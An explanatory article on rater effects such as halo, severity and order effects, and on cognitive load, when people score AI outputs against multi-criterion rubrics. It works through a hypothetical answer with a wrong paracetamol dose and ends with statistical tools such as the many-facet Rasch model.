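# Rater effects and cognitive load when people score AI outputs on many criteria

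## How people score AI outputs on many criteria

A rater effect is a systematic difference in scores caused by the rater or the scoring task rather than by the thing scored. Psychologists have studied these effects for more than a century, mostly in ratings of employees, soldiers and school essays. These effects matter for artificial intelligence because people now score AI outputs in much the same way. They read an answer, then score it on one criterion after another, such as correctness, tone and risk of harm.

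Each entry on the list is a criterion, one aspect of quality that gets its own score. The written list, with instructions for scoring each criterion, is the rubric. A rater is whoever assigns the scores, usually a person but sometimes a language-model judge, which developers prompt to score outputs against a rubric. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits language models that mark essays to see whether they show the effects that researchers have long documented in human essay markers.

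### Where the scores go

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two anonymous models side by side. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or declared a tie on each of four criteria, and then did the same for the overall winner. The ranking of the 28 models depended on the criterion. For example, xAI's Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety but in only 10% on the overall winner, so they often preferred one model overall without rating either as more trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have converged on safety, or that safety is hard to judge in an open-ended chat.

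Developers also use ratings to train a reward model, which learns to predict raters' scores or preferences and supplies the signal for further training. Separate scores are useful for this because criteria can conflict. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, give the example of a depressed user who asks for ways to end their life. They class an answer that complies as helpful but harmful, a flat refusal as harmless but unhelpful, and a reply that declines, offers sympathy and points to a hotline as both harmless and helpful. (Their own training method uses automated evaluators instead of people.) A single score could not show helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Some rubrics do not separate the two criteria this clearly. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, the safety criteria for annotators include avoiding harm,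 sticking to facts and providing practical value, so a rater who follows them will mark a harmless but useless answer down on safety.

In safety testing, the scores are the final result. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five licensed physicians read three models' answers to 30 medical questions from a public internet forum. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including potential harm and whether the answer conveyed the right urgency, and marked yes or no for two kinds of error. Each physician made 630 judgements. Ten lay raters scored the same 90 answers on three other criteria, including trustworthiness. Other evaluations are smaller. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), four trained raters scored 60 model-written interpretations of interview excerpts on three criteria.

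### One rating task on the screen

A rating form can be very simple. The medical experts in *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) used a Google Form that showed the clinical question, the answer below it, and then three criteria with 5-point scales. They gave only numbers, without reasons.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had five participants score eight texts that language models had written for a simulated workplace assistant, and interviewed them. Each page showed one text, a box with the source material, and ten 5-point scales: honesty, comprehensibility, and four narrower sub-criteria under each. The participants took about 26 minutes on average, or roughly 20 seconds for each of the 80 scores, including reading time. All five complained of repeated scrolling and wanted the text to stay in view while they answered.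 Participants in the wider study, which also tried other rating methods, had trouble telling readability from fluency and comprehensibility from understandability, even with written definitions. Five people are too few to rank the models, which are now old, but the complaints were about the page rather than the models.

In a hypothetical case, an adult with a fever asks an AI assistant how to take paracetamol (acetaminophen). The opening of the answer is fluent, confident, well organized and accurate. But near the end, the answer gives the maximum daily dose as 8 grams, when the usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams. A rater scores the answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on eight criteria: correctness, completeness, relevance, safety, clarity, fluency, conciseness and tone. On safety, a 5 means no risk of harm.

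In overall scoring, the rater instead gives one number for the whole answer. The four computer-science students who rated texts for *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) did this, and were told to weigh fluency first, relevance second (including whether the response correctly addressed the instruction) and substance third. Under that ordering, the paracetamol answer would probably do well. In per-criterion scoring, each criterion has its own scale, as it did for the crowdworkers in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025). Some forms mix the two. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated an answer on clarity, supportiveness and other criteria, and also responded to the statement "overall, I like this answer."

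Raters using per-criterion scoring can score all criteria of an output in one task (simultaneous rating), as Popp's participants did, or score each criterion in its own task (separate rating). Simultaneous rating saves reading time but increases cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on limited working memory and attention. With eight criteria, that load can be considerable. The rater of the paracetamol answer has to keep the text in mind, remember how clarity differs from fluency, decide what a 3 means on each scale, and also notice a wrong number.

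Clarifications to the rubric can add to raters' cognitive load. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians rated each answer to questions about diabetes on six criteria. During the review, the organisers advised them not to mark a good explanation down on actionability if the question did not call for next steps. The advice is sensible, but it gives raters another exception to remember. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on human evaluation, cites research in which high cognitive load lowered agreement between raters, and notes that even choosing a number from 1 to 5 can be demanding.

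### Severity, central tendency and halo

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters give the same outputs, and leniency is the opposite. Some older studies measured severity against the midpoint of the scale. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) object in *Rating the Ratings*, a review of research on ratings of people at work, that this assumes average performance is at the midpoint. A good model's outputs should be well above the midpoint.

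Rater severity affects scores on some criteria more than others. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored recordings of AI agents. A recording's fortnightly batch explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised the figure to 16.2%. The reviewers differed on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether the video had frozen. By analogy, severity should affect the paracetamol answer's score for tone more than its score on a yes-or-no question about whether the dose is right.

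Central tendency is overuse of the middle of the scale. Saal and colleagues distinguish it from restriction of range, where scores cluster anywhere on the scale. A rater who gives every answer a 4 out of 5 restricts the range without showing central tendency. In recommender-system research cited by Elangovan and colleagues, people who rated the same item twice were less consistent in the middle of the scale than at the extremes. A rater can give a 3 because the answer seems average or because they are unsure.

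The halo effect occurs when an overall impression, or one salient criterion, pulls the scores on separate criteria closer together. The term goes back to Edward Thorndike, who examined army officers' ratings of their men for intelligence, physique, leadership and character (Thorndike, 1920). One officer had rated 137 aviation cadets, and *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reproduces the correlations between his ratings. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect positive linear relation.) Intelligence correlated 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. For three further raters, physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

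Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". Physical presence might help an officer to lead, but it is hard to see why it should correlate with intelligence nearly as closely as with leadership. He thought the raters could not judge a man's qualities separately, and that their general feeling that he was good or inferior influenced each rating.

The argument depends on how high the correlations should have been. Some of the similarity may have been real, since intelligent officers may well lead better. Similarly, a model that gets its facts right often writes clearly too. The true correlation between criteria is the part that exists because good outputs tend to be good in several ways. Researchers cannot tell from high correlations alone how much is true and how much is halo, so they need experiments or statistical models of the ratings to separate the two.

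Saal and colleagues also report a distinction between a weak and a strong version of the effect. In the weak version, the rater uses a general impression to fill gaps in information. For example, a rater who does not know the paracetamol limit assumes that such a competent answer has it right. In the strong version, the impression changes the score even though the rater has all the information needed to judge the criterion independently. This rater knows that 8 grams is too much but still gives correctness a 4. Only an experiment can establish the strong version. The remedies also differ, because a reference text with the right dose would help the first rater but might do little for the second.

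People who score AI outputs may mistake fluency for truth, which Elangovan and colleagues describe as a halo effect. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 relied on rating scales of this kind to judge factual correctness and completeness. Their argument for the halo effect draws on psychological research, not on an experiment with raters of AI outputs, so it gives a good reason to look for the effect but doesn't show how large it is.

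### Three kinds of order

In the paracetamol answer, the halo effect would start from an early impression. "Early" could refer to the order of information within the output, criteria on the form, or outputs in the session. Discussions of order effects often don't distinguish between these.

The polished opening of the paracetamol answer comes before the wrong dose. Evaluators can't change that order without rewriting the answer, but they can influence what raters know before they score. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), specialist physicians assessed consultations that ran over three visits. They rated each visit separately but had the material from all three from the start, so a physician scoring the first visit could already know about a mistake in the third.

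The evaluator chooses the order of criteria on the form. If fluency comes first, the rater starts by recording something good about the answer and can see that score when scoring correctness. If correctness comes first, the rater has to start by looking for errors. The distance between criteria on the form may also matter. Saal and colleagues mention a 1949 report that the correlation between two traits seemed to vary with how far apart they were on the rating form, an effect the report called proximity error.

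Scores can also depend on what else the rater reads in the session. A rater may score the paracetamol answer more generously after five pieces of gibberish than after five excellent answers. The first few outputs can set the rater's idea of what deserves a 3.

Evaluators commonly randomise the order of outputs. The raters in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* and the patients in *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* saw the answers in random order, and Popp and colleagues shuffled both the texts and the questions for most of their methods. Shuffling outputs makes comparisons between models fairer because no model always comes first. It does not address impressions that form within a single answer, because a rater who reads from the top still reads the opening before any later error.

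### The profile and the average

Suppose three raters score the paracetamol answer. Rater A judges each criterion on its own. Rater B is so impressed with the opening that they raise all eight scores. Rater C is equally impressed but scores severely. The scores are invented.

| Criterion | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance | 4 | 5 | 3 |
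| Safety | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Clarity | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fluency | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Conciseness | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Tone | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3.1** | **4.5** | **3.1** |

A developer can learn from Rater A's scores that the writing is fine but the content is dangerous, and can't learn this from Rater B's. The opening raised the safety score by three points and the fluency score by only one, partly because fluency was already near the top of the scale. The distortion is therefore largest on safety, the criterion where the error should have been most visible.

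Rater B's average is noticeably higher than Rater A's. Rater C's average is the same as Rater A's because Rater C's severity cancelled the lift from the halo, so anyone who checked only the averages would conclude that A and C agree. Nobody could tell from Rater C's column alone that a halo produced it, because a rater with a strong central tendency and no particular opinion of the opening might have given the same scores.

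The consequences depend on how the scores are used. A reward model trained on scores like C's would get almost no signal that the dose was a problem. In a safety test, a 3 might allow a release that a 1 would have stopped. When evaluators compare two models, the lift from a good opening may roughly cancel out if both models open their answers equally well. If only one opens well, it can score higher on safety because of its prose.

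## Theories of why early impressions last

The wrong dose in the paracetamol answer comes near the end, when the rater may already think well of the answer. A primacy effect occurs when information met early influences a judgement more than information met late, and a recency effect is the reverse. These terms name the result but don't explain it. A rater might give the answer 4 for safety because they took "8 grams" for a typing slip, because they were skimming by then, or because they read the figure properly but thought it less serious than if they had seen it alone. Each explanation has its own theory, and the theories differ on which errors raters will miss and what would help. The experiments behind them used descriptions of people, products and numbers, so they apply to AI outputs by analogy.

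### Early traits change the meaning of later ones

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read college students lists of adjectives, each said to describe one person, and asked them to write a short sketch of that person. In one experiment, 34 students heard that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 heard the same six words in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described a "problem" whose difficulties held his abilities back. Students' interpretations of the middle words changed most. One student who heard "intelligent" first said the man was probably stubborn because he knew what he was talking about. Students who heard "envious" first tended to see impulsiveness as a fault.

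Asch concluded that the first words set up a direction, and that listeners fit later words to it if they can. To support this, he asked other students for synonyms of "strong" as it appeared in different lists. After "kind, wise, honest", they gave synonyms such as fearless and helpful, and after "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous", they gave ruthless and overbearing. So the students had understood "strong" differently in the two lists, rather than simply giving it less weight in one of them.

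In the experiment closest to the paracetamol case, Asch put a bad trait at the end of a good list: intelligent, skillful, industrious, determined, practical, cautious, evasive. The results were less clear than with the first list, but students still tended to form a better impression when "evasive" came last than when it came first. Their comments show that they handled the late contradiction in different ways. One student treated "evasive" as a minor trait, and another left it out of the first impression completely. For a third, it changed the whole impression and made the person seem sneaky.

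On this account, raters are more likely to excuse a late error when it is open to interpretation. They can read "evasive" as "discreet", for example. An answer that ends with "take another dose if the fever persists" is similarly ambiguous, because a rater impressed by the careful opening may assume that the writer meant another dose within the daily limit. A figure of 8 grams is much less ambiguous, although a charitable rater could still call it a slip.

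Asch also disagreed with the idea that a halo raises or lowers every trait alike. In another experiment, 90 students heard a list of a person's traits that included "warm", and 76 heard the same list with "cold" in its place. The change strongly affected whether they thought the person generous, humorous or popular, but had little or no effect on whether they thought him reliable, honest or persistent. If something similar happens with AI outputs, a friendly opening could raise the scores for tone and relevance without changing the safety score, and an analyst who looked only for a rise in every score would miss the effect.

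Asch's order effect was far from universal. When he read both orders of the first list to a further 24 students, 14 said that their impression had changed and 10 said that it had not. Some of those 10 explained that they had waited for the whole list before deciding. Later attempts to repeat Asch's experiments have had mixed results. One found a small primacy effect, and Nauts and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that warmth has the special priority he gave it. (Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted the order test for three language models, which did not reproduce the human pattern consistently.)

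### Late items count for less

Norman Anderson, who spent decades on how people combine information, thought that words could keep their meaning and still produce a primacy effect. In his averaging account, each item has a value *s* and a weight *w*, and the impression *R* is the weighted average:

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here s₀ is the attitude the person had before receiving any information, and w₀ is its weight. If the weights depend on position, the order of the information affects the final attitude.

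Suppose an answer has four parts. Three are worth 5, and one, which gives the wrong dose, is worth 1. For simplicity, this example omits the initial attitude. With equal weights, the average is 4.0 wherever the error comes. If the weights instead fall from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 as the rater reads on, the weighted average is 3.57 when the error comes first and 4.43 when it comes last.

Anderson considered two reasons why a late item might carry less weight. One is attention decrement, in which people pay less attention as a series goes on. The other is discounting, in which people give an item less weight because it conflicts with the impression they have formed. If the rater of the four-part answer gave the three good parts full weight and the error a quarter of that weight, the average would be 4.69.

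An experimenter could separate the attention and discounting explanations by placing the same error, such as a wrong dose, at the end of a good answer and a poor one. A rater whose attention has faded will underweight the error in both answers, along with anything else near the end, including a useful warning to see a doctor. If the rater is instead discounting details that conflict with the opening, they will underweight the error only in the good answer.

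The older evidence gives some support to attention decrement. *Number averaging behavior*, a 1970 report, found a primacy effect when people saw a series of numbers and then gave their average. Asch's theory does not easily explain this, since it is hard to see how a 7 changes its meaning because it follows a 9. In the earlier work with trait words that the report builds on, primacy usually appeared when people responded only once, at the end, but it disappeared or turned into recency when they had to respond or recall items along the way. Extra responses should keep attention up, but there is no obvious reason they would make contradictory words less contradictory.

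Yates and Curley (1986), in *Contingency judgment*, asked people to judge how strongly two yes-or-no variables were related, though the variables were unrelated. Early cases had more influence than late ones. The researchers warned some participants that they would have to recall how often each combination had occurred, and concluded from the effect of this warning that declining attention was responsible. If declining attention has the same effect on people who score AI outputs, requiring them to respond separately to the last paragraph might help more than advising them to keep an open mind.

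Averaging also causes a problem unrelated to order. With equal weights, nine parts worth 5 and one worth 1 average 4.6, so a long, mostly good answer can score high despite a dangerous sentence, such as one recommending an overdose, even when the rater reads every part with the same care. Averaging may be a fair way to judge clarity, but it is a bad way to judge safety because the accurate sentences do not make the dangerous one less harmful.

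### New information moves towards the favourite

A rater can also read the late detail attentively, give it full weight, and still misjudge it. Research on this possibility began with choices between two options. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that people evaluated new information as more favourable to whichever option they already preferred, even when they had started with no preference and were only beginning to form one. This is usually called predecisional distortion because it occurs before the person has committed to an option.

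In two consumer experiments, *Predecisional distortion of product information* reports the same bias when participants read about two brands, one attribute at a time, without having to choose between them. The bias was about twice as large as the better-known tendency to justify a choice after making it. Professional habits offer limited protection. According to *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, auditors distorted information less than salespeople did, but still substantially, and holding the auditors accountable for their decisions did not reduce the distortion.

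Someone scoring a single AI answer has no second option to favour, so it matters whether distortion also occurs when people evaluate one thing alone. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 118 undergraduates. The students imagined having $150 of birthday money and deciding whether to buy a handheld electronic organiser, and read six descriptions on separate pages. Some read an attractive account of the device's functions first and its price, about $199, fifth, while the others read the price first and the functions fifth. The researchers had written and pretested the other four descriptions to be neutral.

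After each page, students rated from 1 to 9 how much the information on that page alone made the device appeal to them. The four neutral descriptions averaged 6.06 when the functions came first and 4.86 when the price came first. The price scored 4.06 when it came first and 5.02 when it came fifth, so students rated an unaffordable price as roughly neutral once they had a good impression of the device. In the end, 48% of those who read about the functions first said they would buy it, against 22% of those who read the price first.

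A second experiment was closer to scoring with a rubric. Fifty-four undergraduates judged four scholarship applicants one at a time, using six kinds of information such as exam results and letters of recommendation. Half decided whether to award the scholarship, and half rated the applicant's merit from 1 to 9. In the rating group, students who leaned in the applicant's favour after the first item gave the later items an average of 6.61, compared with 4.77 from students who leaned against. The bias was no smaller for ratings than for yes-or-no decisions. But the researchers did not manipulate the first impression, so some of the gap may be ordinary leniency, since a lenient student would score both the first item and the later ones high. The organiser experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled what came first.

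Bond and colleagues attribute the results to a drive for coherence, in which people adjust their reading of new information until it fits what they already think. They cite an experiment on job offers by Simon and colleagues (2004) in which participants rated the attributes of two jobs before, during and after deciding. The ratings became more correlated as participants moved toward a decision, even though the jobs stayed the same. Researchers look for this kind of correlation when they test for halo.

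In the paracetamol case, asking the rater how serious the dosing error is on its own may help tell distortion from discounting. A rater who discounts the error can call it "very serious" and still give it little weight in the overall score. If the rater's view of the error is distorted, they will call it minor and score correctness too high, even when correctness has its own scale.

The repeated questions in these experiments may create the preferences they are supposed to measure. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences in studies of risky choice* tests this in an experiment with 223 people. Leaving out the intermediate questions made no significant difference to their final choices.

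### The belief-adjustment model

The theories so far explain why early information might win. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) wanted to explain why it sometimes loses. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief *S* between 0 and 1, and each new piece of evidence moves it up or down. For the rater, S could be the belief that the answer is safe to follow. If *s* is the strength of the evidence, also between 0 and 1, then:

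- negative evidence lowers belief by a·S·s;
- positive evidence raises belief by b·(1 − S)·s.

The constants *a* and *b* are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Because the drop is proportional to S, the same bad news lowers a high opinion more than a low one. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues) restates the rule for its own experiments, saying that the same disconfirming information has a greater impact when the starting belief is larger.

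For example, a rater with a = b = 0.5 might start undecided, at S = 0.5, and read one good passage and one bad passage, each of strength 0.8. If the good passage comes first, belief rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20, to 0.70. The bad passage then lowers it by 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.28, to 0.42. If the bad passage comes first, belief falls to 0.30 and then rises by 0.28, to 0.58. The rater ends with a better opinion when the good passage comes last, which is a recency effect.

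If the rater is only half as sensitive to the second passage, because they are tired or have stopped reading closely, the second step shrinks from 0.28 to 0.14 and the result reverses.

| Order | After first passage | After second, full sensitivity | After second, half sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Bad, then good | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The switch from recency to primacy happens when sensitivity to the second passage falls by a little under 30%, so a modest loss of attention is enough to cause it.

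With constant sensitivity, the recency effect (the gap between the two final beliefs) always equals (a × strength of the bad passage) × (b × strength of the good one), which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the example. The gap doesn't depend on the starting belief, and it grows as the two passages become more extreme. Consistent with this, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. It also reports that recency persisted even after participants had been trained on the task. If all the evidence points the same way, the steps multiply together and order makes no difference, so two good passages leave the same belief in either order.

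Practice doesn't seem to remove these effects. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments in which participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two successive clues and received feedback over a series of trials. Their judgements still generally followed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected the outcome for mixed evidence to depend on how long the series is, how complex the items are, and whether people respond after every item or only at the end.

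| Series of mixed evidence | Response after each item | One response at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

People who respond after every item revise as they go, so the contrast effect applies in full. People who respond once, after a few simple items, can start from the first item and make a single adjustment for the rest, which favours the first item. Complex items are too hard to combine in one step, so people revise as they read, even if they respond only at the end. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new evidence. Bond and colleagues summarise the model as predicting recency in short and relatively simple tasks, without distinguishing between responding after every item and responding once at the end.

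It is unclear which row describes someone scoring an AI answer. The rater usually responds once, after reading, and the material is complex, but the length of the series depends on how the answer is divided. The late error in the paracetamol answer should count for more than an early one if the answer is a short series of five paragraphs, but it may count for less if the answer is a long series of twenty-five sentences. The model was built for experiments in which the researcher presents evidence in separate pieces, and continuous prose has no such pieces.

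The results for the electronic organiser also don't fit the model well. Those students responded after every page, which should have produced recency, yet their decisions favoured what they had read first. Distortion could explain this. If a good first impression makes the price seem half as bad, then s is halved, and since the equation multiplies a, S and s together, halving s has the same effect on the final belief as halving a. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the overall score alone whether the rater read carelessly or charitably, and also needs the rater's judgement of the error by itself.

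### Where cognitive load could come in

John Sweller, an educational psychologist, developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s from research on how students solve problems. It starts from the fact that working memory can hold only a few new things at once. Some of the load, which Sweller called intrinsic, comes from the task itself, especially when a person has to consider several elements together. The rest, called extraneous load, comes from how the task is presented. For a rater, telling clarity from fluency while judging a dose is mostly intrinsic load, while the scrolling that annoyed participants in Popp and colleagues' study is extraneous.

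Sweller's theory is about learning, so applying it to scoring requires a further argument, that revising an impression takes mental effort. A rater who reaches "8 grams" has to notice that the number is odd, remember or look up the limit, decide which of the eight criteria it affects, and change the scores they were going to give on those criteria. A rater who is also trying to remember eight definitions has less capacity for this. In the belief-adjustment model, that would mean lower sensitivity to late evidence, as in the right-hand column of the worked example. In Asch's terms, it is easier to push a contradiction into the background than to form a new impression.

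Cognitive load could also affect people's ability to wait before forming a judgement. Some of Asch's students said they avoided the order effect by holding back until they had heard the whole list. This is much harder with a page of medical advice than with six adjectives, so a rater who intends to suspend judgement may be unable to.

However, an overloaded rater might instead forget the opening and score from whatever they read last. Hogarth and Einhorn expected complexity to produce recency in short series. Bond and colleagues cite Hastie and Park's (1986) distinction between judgements people form while reading, which tend to show primacy, and judgements they construct later from memory, which tend to show recency. Elangovan and colleagues mention lower agreement between raters under high load, which is consistent with either effect. Cognitive load theory gives a reason to expect overloaded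 raters to revise their judgements less well, but only an experiment that varies both the load and the position of the error can show which way the scores move.

### When trusting the opening is reasonable

Primacy can also be reasonable, because a good opening is evidence about the rest of an answer, and a rater who can't check everything should use that evidence. Suppose that 5% of answers with careful openings contain a serious error, compared with 25% of answers with sloppy ones. A rater sees a dose that looks slightly odd, and such doubts are ten times as likely when there really is an error. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an error is then about 34% in the careful answer and 77% in the sloppy one, so the rater is right to draw different conclusions from the same doubt.

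This defence justifies using the opening but not an order effect. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), a decision theory paper, notes that someone who applies Bayes' rule to a single prior (one set of starting probabilities) ends with the same beliefs whatever order the information arrives in. The rater should therefore reach 34% whether the odd dose comes before or after the careful passage. If moving the error changes the score, the rater isn't reasoning this way, unless the position itself carries information. It might, since writers often put important things first. The replication that found a small primacy effect in Asch's task also tested for a conversational explanation of this kind and found no evidence for it.

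The same paper describes a less extreme departure from Bayes' rule that does produce primacy. A person begins with several possible priors and updates only some of them as information arrives. For example, a rater might start out thinking that the answer could come from a careful system or from one that writes well but gets facts wrong. After the polished opening, the rater drops the second possibility. When the wrong dose turns up, the rater no longer considers the explanation that fits it best. Each step looks sensible, but the early inference affects every later judgment.

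Some of the shifts in Bond and colleagues' experiment may also not be distortions. A price of $199 may really be more appealing once the buyer knows how much the device can do. The students had instructions to consider only the information on the page, but the value of one feature can depend on the others. Asch similarly argued that understanding a person clearly may require seeing their traits in relation to each other, so judging each trait in isolation is not necessarily more accurate.

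How far this excuses a rater of AI outputs depends on the criterion. Whether a joke suits the tone of an answer depends on the surrounding text, so a score that takes the opening into account may be the better one. The maximum dose of paracetamol is 4 grams however well the answer is written. A careful opening gives a rater some reason to trust the stated dose before checking it, but no reason to raise its correctness score once they know the limit.

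## Measuring rater effects in a table of scores

Two raters can give the paracetamol answer the same safety score for different reasons. Evaluators usually have little more than a table of scores, so they have to look for rater effects in its patterns. In the invented table below, four raters score the same four answers from 1 to 5. Each cell lists the scores for correctness, clarity and tone, in that order.

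| | Rater D | Rater E | Rater F | Rater G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Answer 2 | 2, 5, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 5, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Answer 3 | 4, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Answer 4 | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

### Four simple indices

| Index | Rater D | Rater E | Rater F | Rater G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 3.42 | 2.42 | 3.58 | 3.00 |
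| Standard deviation of all scores | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| Average variance across criteria within an answer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of correctness with clarity | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.95 | none |

A rater's mean score is the simplest measure of severity. Rater E's mean is a full point below Rater D's, and the answers can't explain the gap because both raters read the same ones. *Beyond reliability*, a study of assessors who scored people's performance in simulations, classed an assessor as extremely severe if their mean was at least two standard deviations below the group's. That rule only works in larger groups. Among four raters, nobody's mean can be more than 1.5 standard deviations from the group's, because one extreme rater also increases the standard deviation.

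The standard deviation of all a rater's scores shows how much of the scale they use. Ten of Rater G's twelve scores were 3s, which suggests central tendency. The other three raters' scores for the same answers make it unlikely that the answers were uniformly mediocre.

The variance across criteria within one answer is more useful for detecting halo. It is close to zero for both Rater F and Rater G. G's scores hardly vary at all, whereas F uses most of the scale across answers but gives each answer nearly the same score on every criterion. *Beyond reliability* used this kind of spread to look for halo and noted that there is no standard way to calculate the effect.

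The correlation between criteria points the same way for F. It is identical for D and E, since a correlation ignores how high or low the scores are overall. G has no correlation because G gave every answer 3 for correctness, and a score that never changes can't correlate with anything. (Four answers are far too few for a real correlation, but the arithmetic is the same with four hundred.)

### Good qualities often go together

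No calculation on Rater F's scores alone can separate halo from a true correlation between criteria. The scores look like a clear case of halo, but F may be right. D and F disagree most about Answer 2, which D found clear but largely incorrect. If Answer 2 is accurate, F's scores for it are fair and D has made a mistake. Someone has to check the facts in the answer to find out.

The same problem affects published ratings. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues gathered people's ratings of computer-generated text for six tasks, including translation, summarisation and dialogue, and correlated the criteria within each task. The systems rated are now old. Most of the correlations were below 0.5, and the highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable people found a chatbot. "Interesting" and "enjoyable" mean nearly the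 same thing in a conversation, so a rater with no halo would often score them alike. A correlation of 0.3 between fluency and factual coverage could contain more halo, if the two are unrelated.

These modest numbers also don't show that the raters kept the criteria well apart. Sai and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which compares how often two criteria put a pair of outputs in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. It usually gives lower values than the ordinary correlation Thorndike used. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, his 0.51 to 0.64 for the aviation cadets would be about 0.34 to 0.44 on Kendall's measure, well within the range that Sai and colleagues call moderate.

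Random error also lowers correlations. If two criteria truly correlate at 0.8 but unrelated random errors make up half the variance in each set of scores, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. A low correlation may therefore come from careless scoring rather than from raters distinguishing the criteria well.

Sai and colleagues also altered texts so that only one quality should suffer, for example by giving the wrong name for a film's director, and asked people how much they would change their scores. They did this to test automatic metrics, but evaluators could use the same method to test for halo. If a rater lowers the fluency score after the name changes, true correlation cannot be the reason, because the sentence is as fluent as before.

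### The many-facet Rasch model

A low score can come from a poor output, a severe rater or a criterion on which few outputs do well. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates all three on one scale. For any two adjacent scores, such as 2 and 3, it uses this equation:

log(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower score) = output quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold

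The threshold is the difficulty of that step on the scale. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the rater has a severity of 0.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between "fair" (2) and "good" (3) is 0. The result is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.3. If the rater gives one of these two scores, the probability that it is the higher one is 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 0.57. For a rater one unit more severe, the result is −0.7 and the probability falls to 0.33.

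Applying the equation to each step in turn gives a probability for every score. With thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 on a four-point scale, the same answer gets these predictions:

| Score | First rater | Rater one unit more severe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | 8% | 32% |
| 2 (fair) | 30% | 43% |
| 3 (good) | 41% | 21% |
| 4 (excellent) | 20% | 4% |
| **Expected score** | **2.7** | **2.0** |

Software estimates the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds that best fit the whole table of scores. Only the differences between these values matter, since adding 1 to every quality and every severity would leave all the predictions unchanged. Raters therefore need to have scored some of the same outputs, or be linked through other raters who did. If D and E read separate batches and nobody else read both, E's low scores could come from severity or from bad answers, and the scores would not be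 enough to determine which.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) fitted the model to scores from 15 trained raters. The raters had judged news summaries, most of them written by language models, on 7-point scales for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. This version of the model also gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can measure central tendency, the overuse of the middle of the scale. Raters with this tendency have thresholds that are far apart, because only a large change in quality moves them to an extreme score. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also stood out on this measure.

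Several raters' severity estimates also changed from one summarising system to another, although some of these estimates came from few scores. The basic model cannot represent such changes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists this among the model's limits, along with its assumptions that all raters are equally consistent and that severity does not depend on the order in which they rate. If a rater becomes harsher during a long session, the basic model will assign them a single severity between their earlier and later levels.

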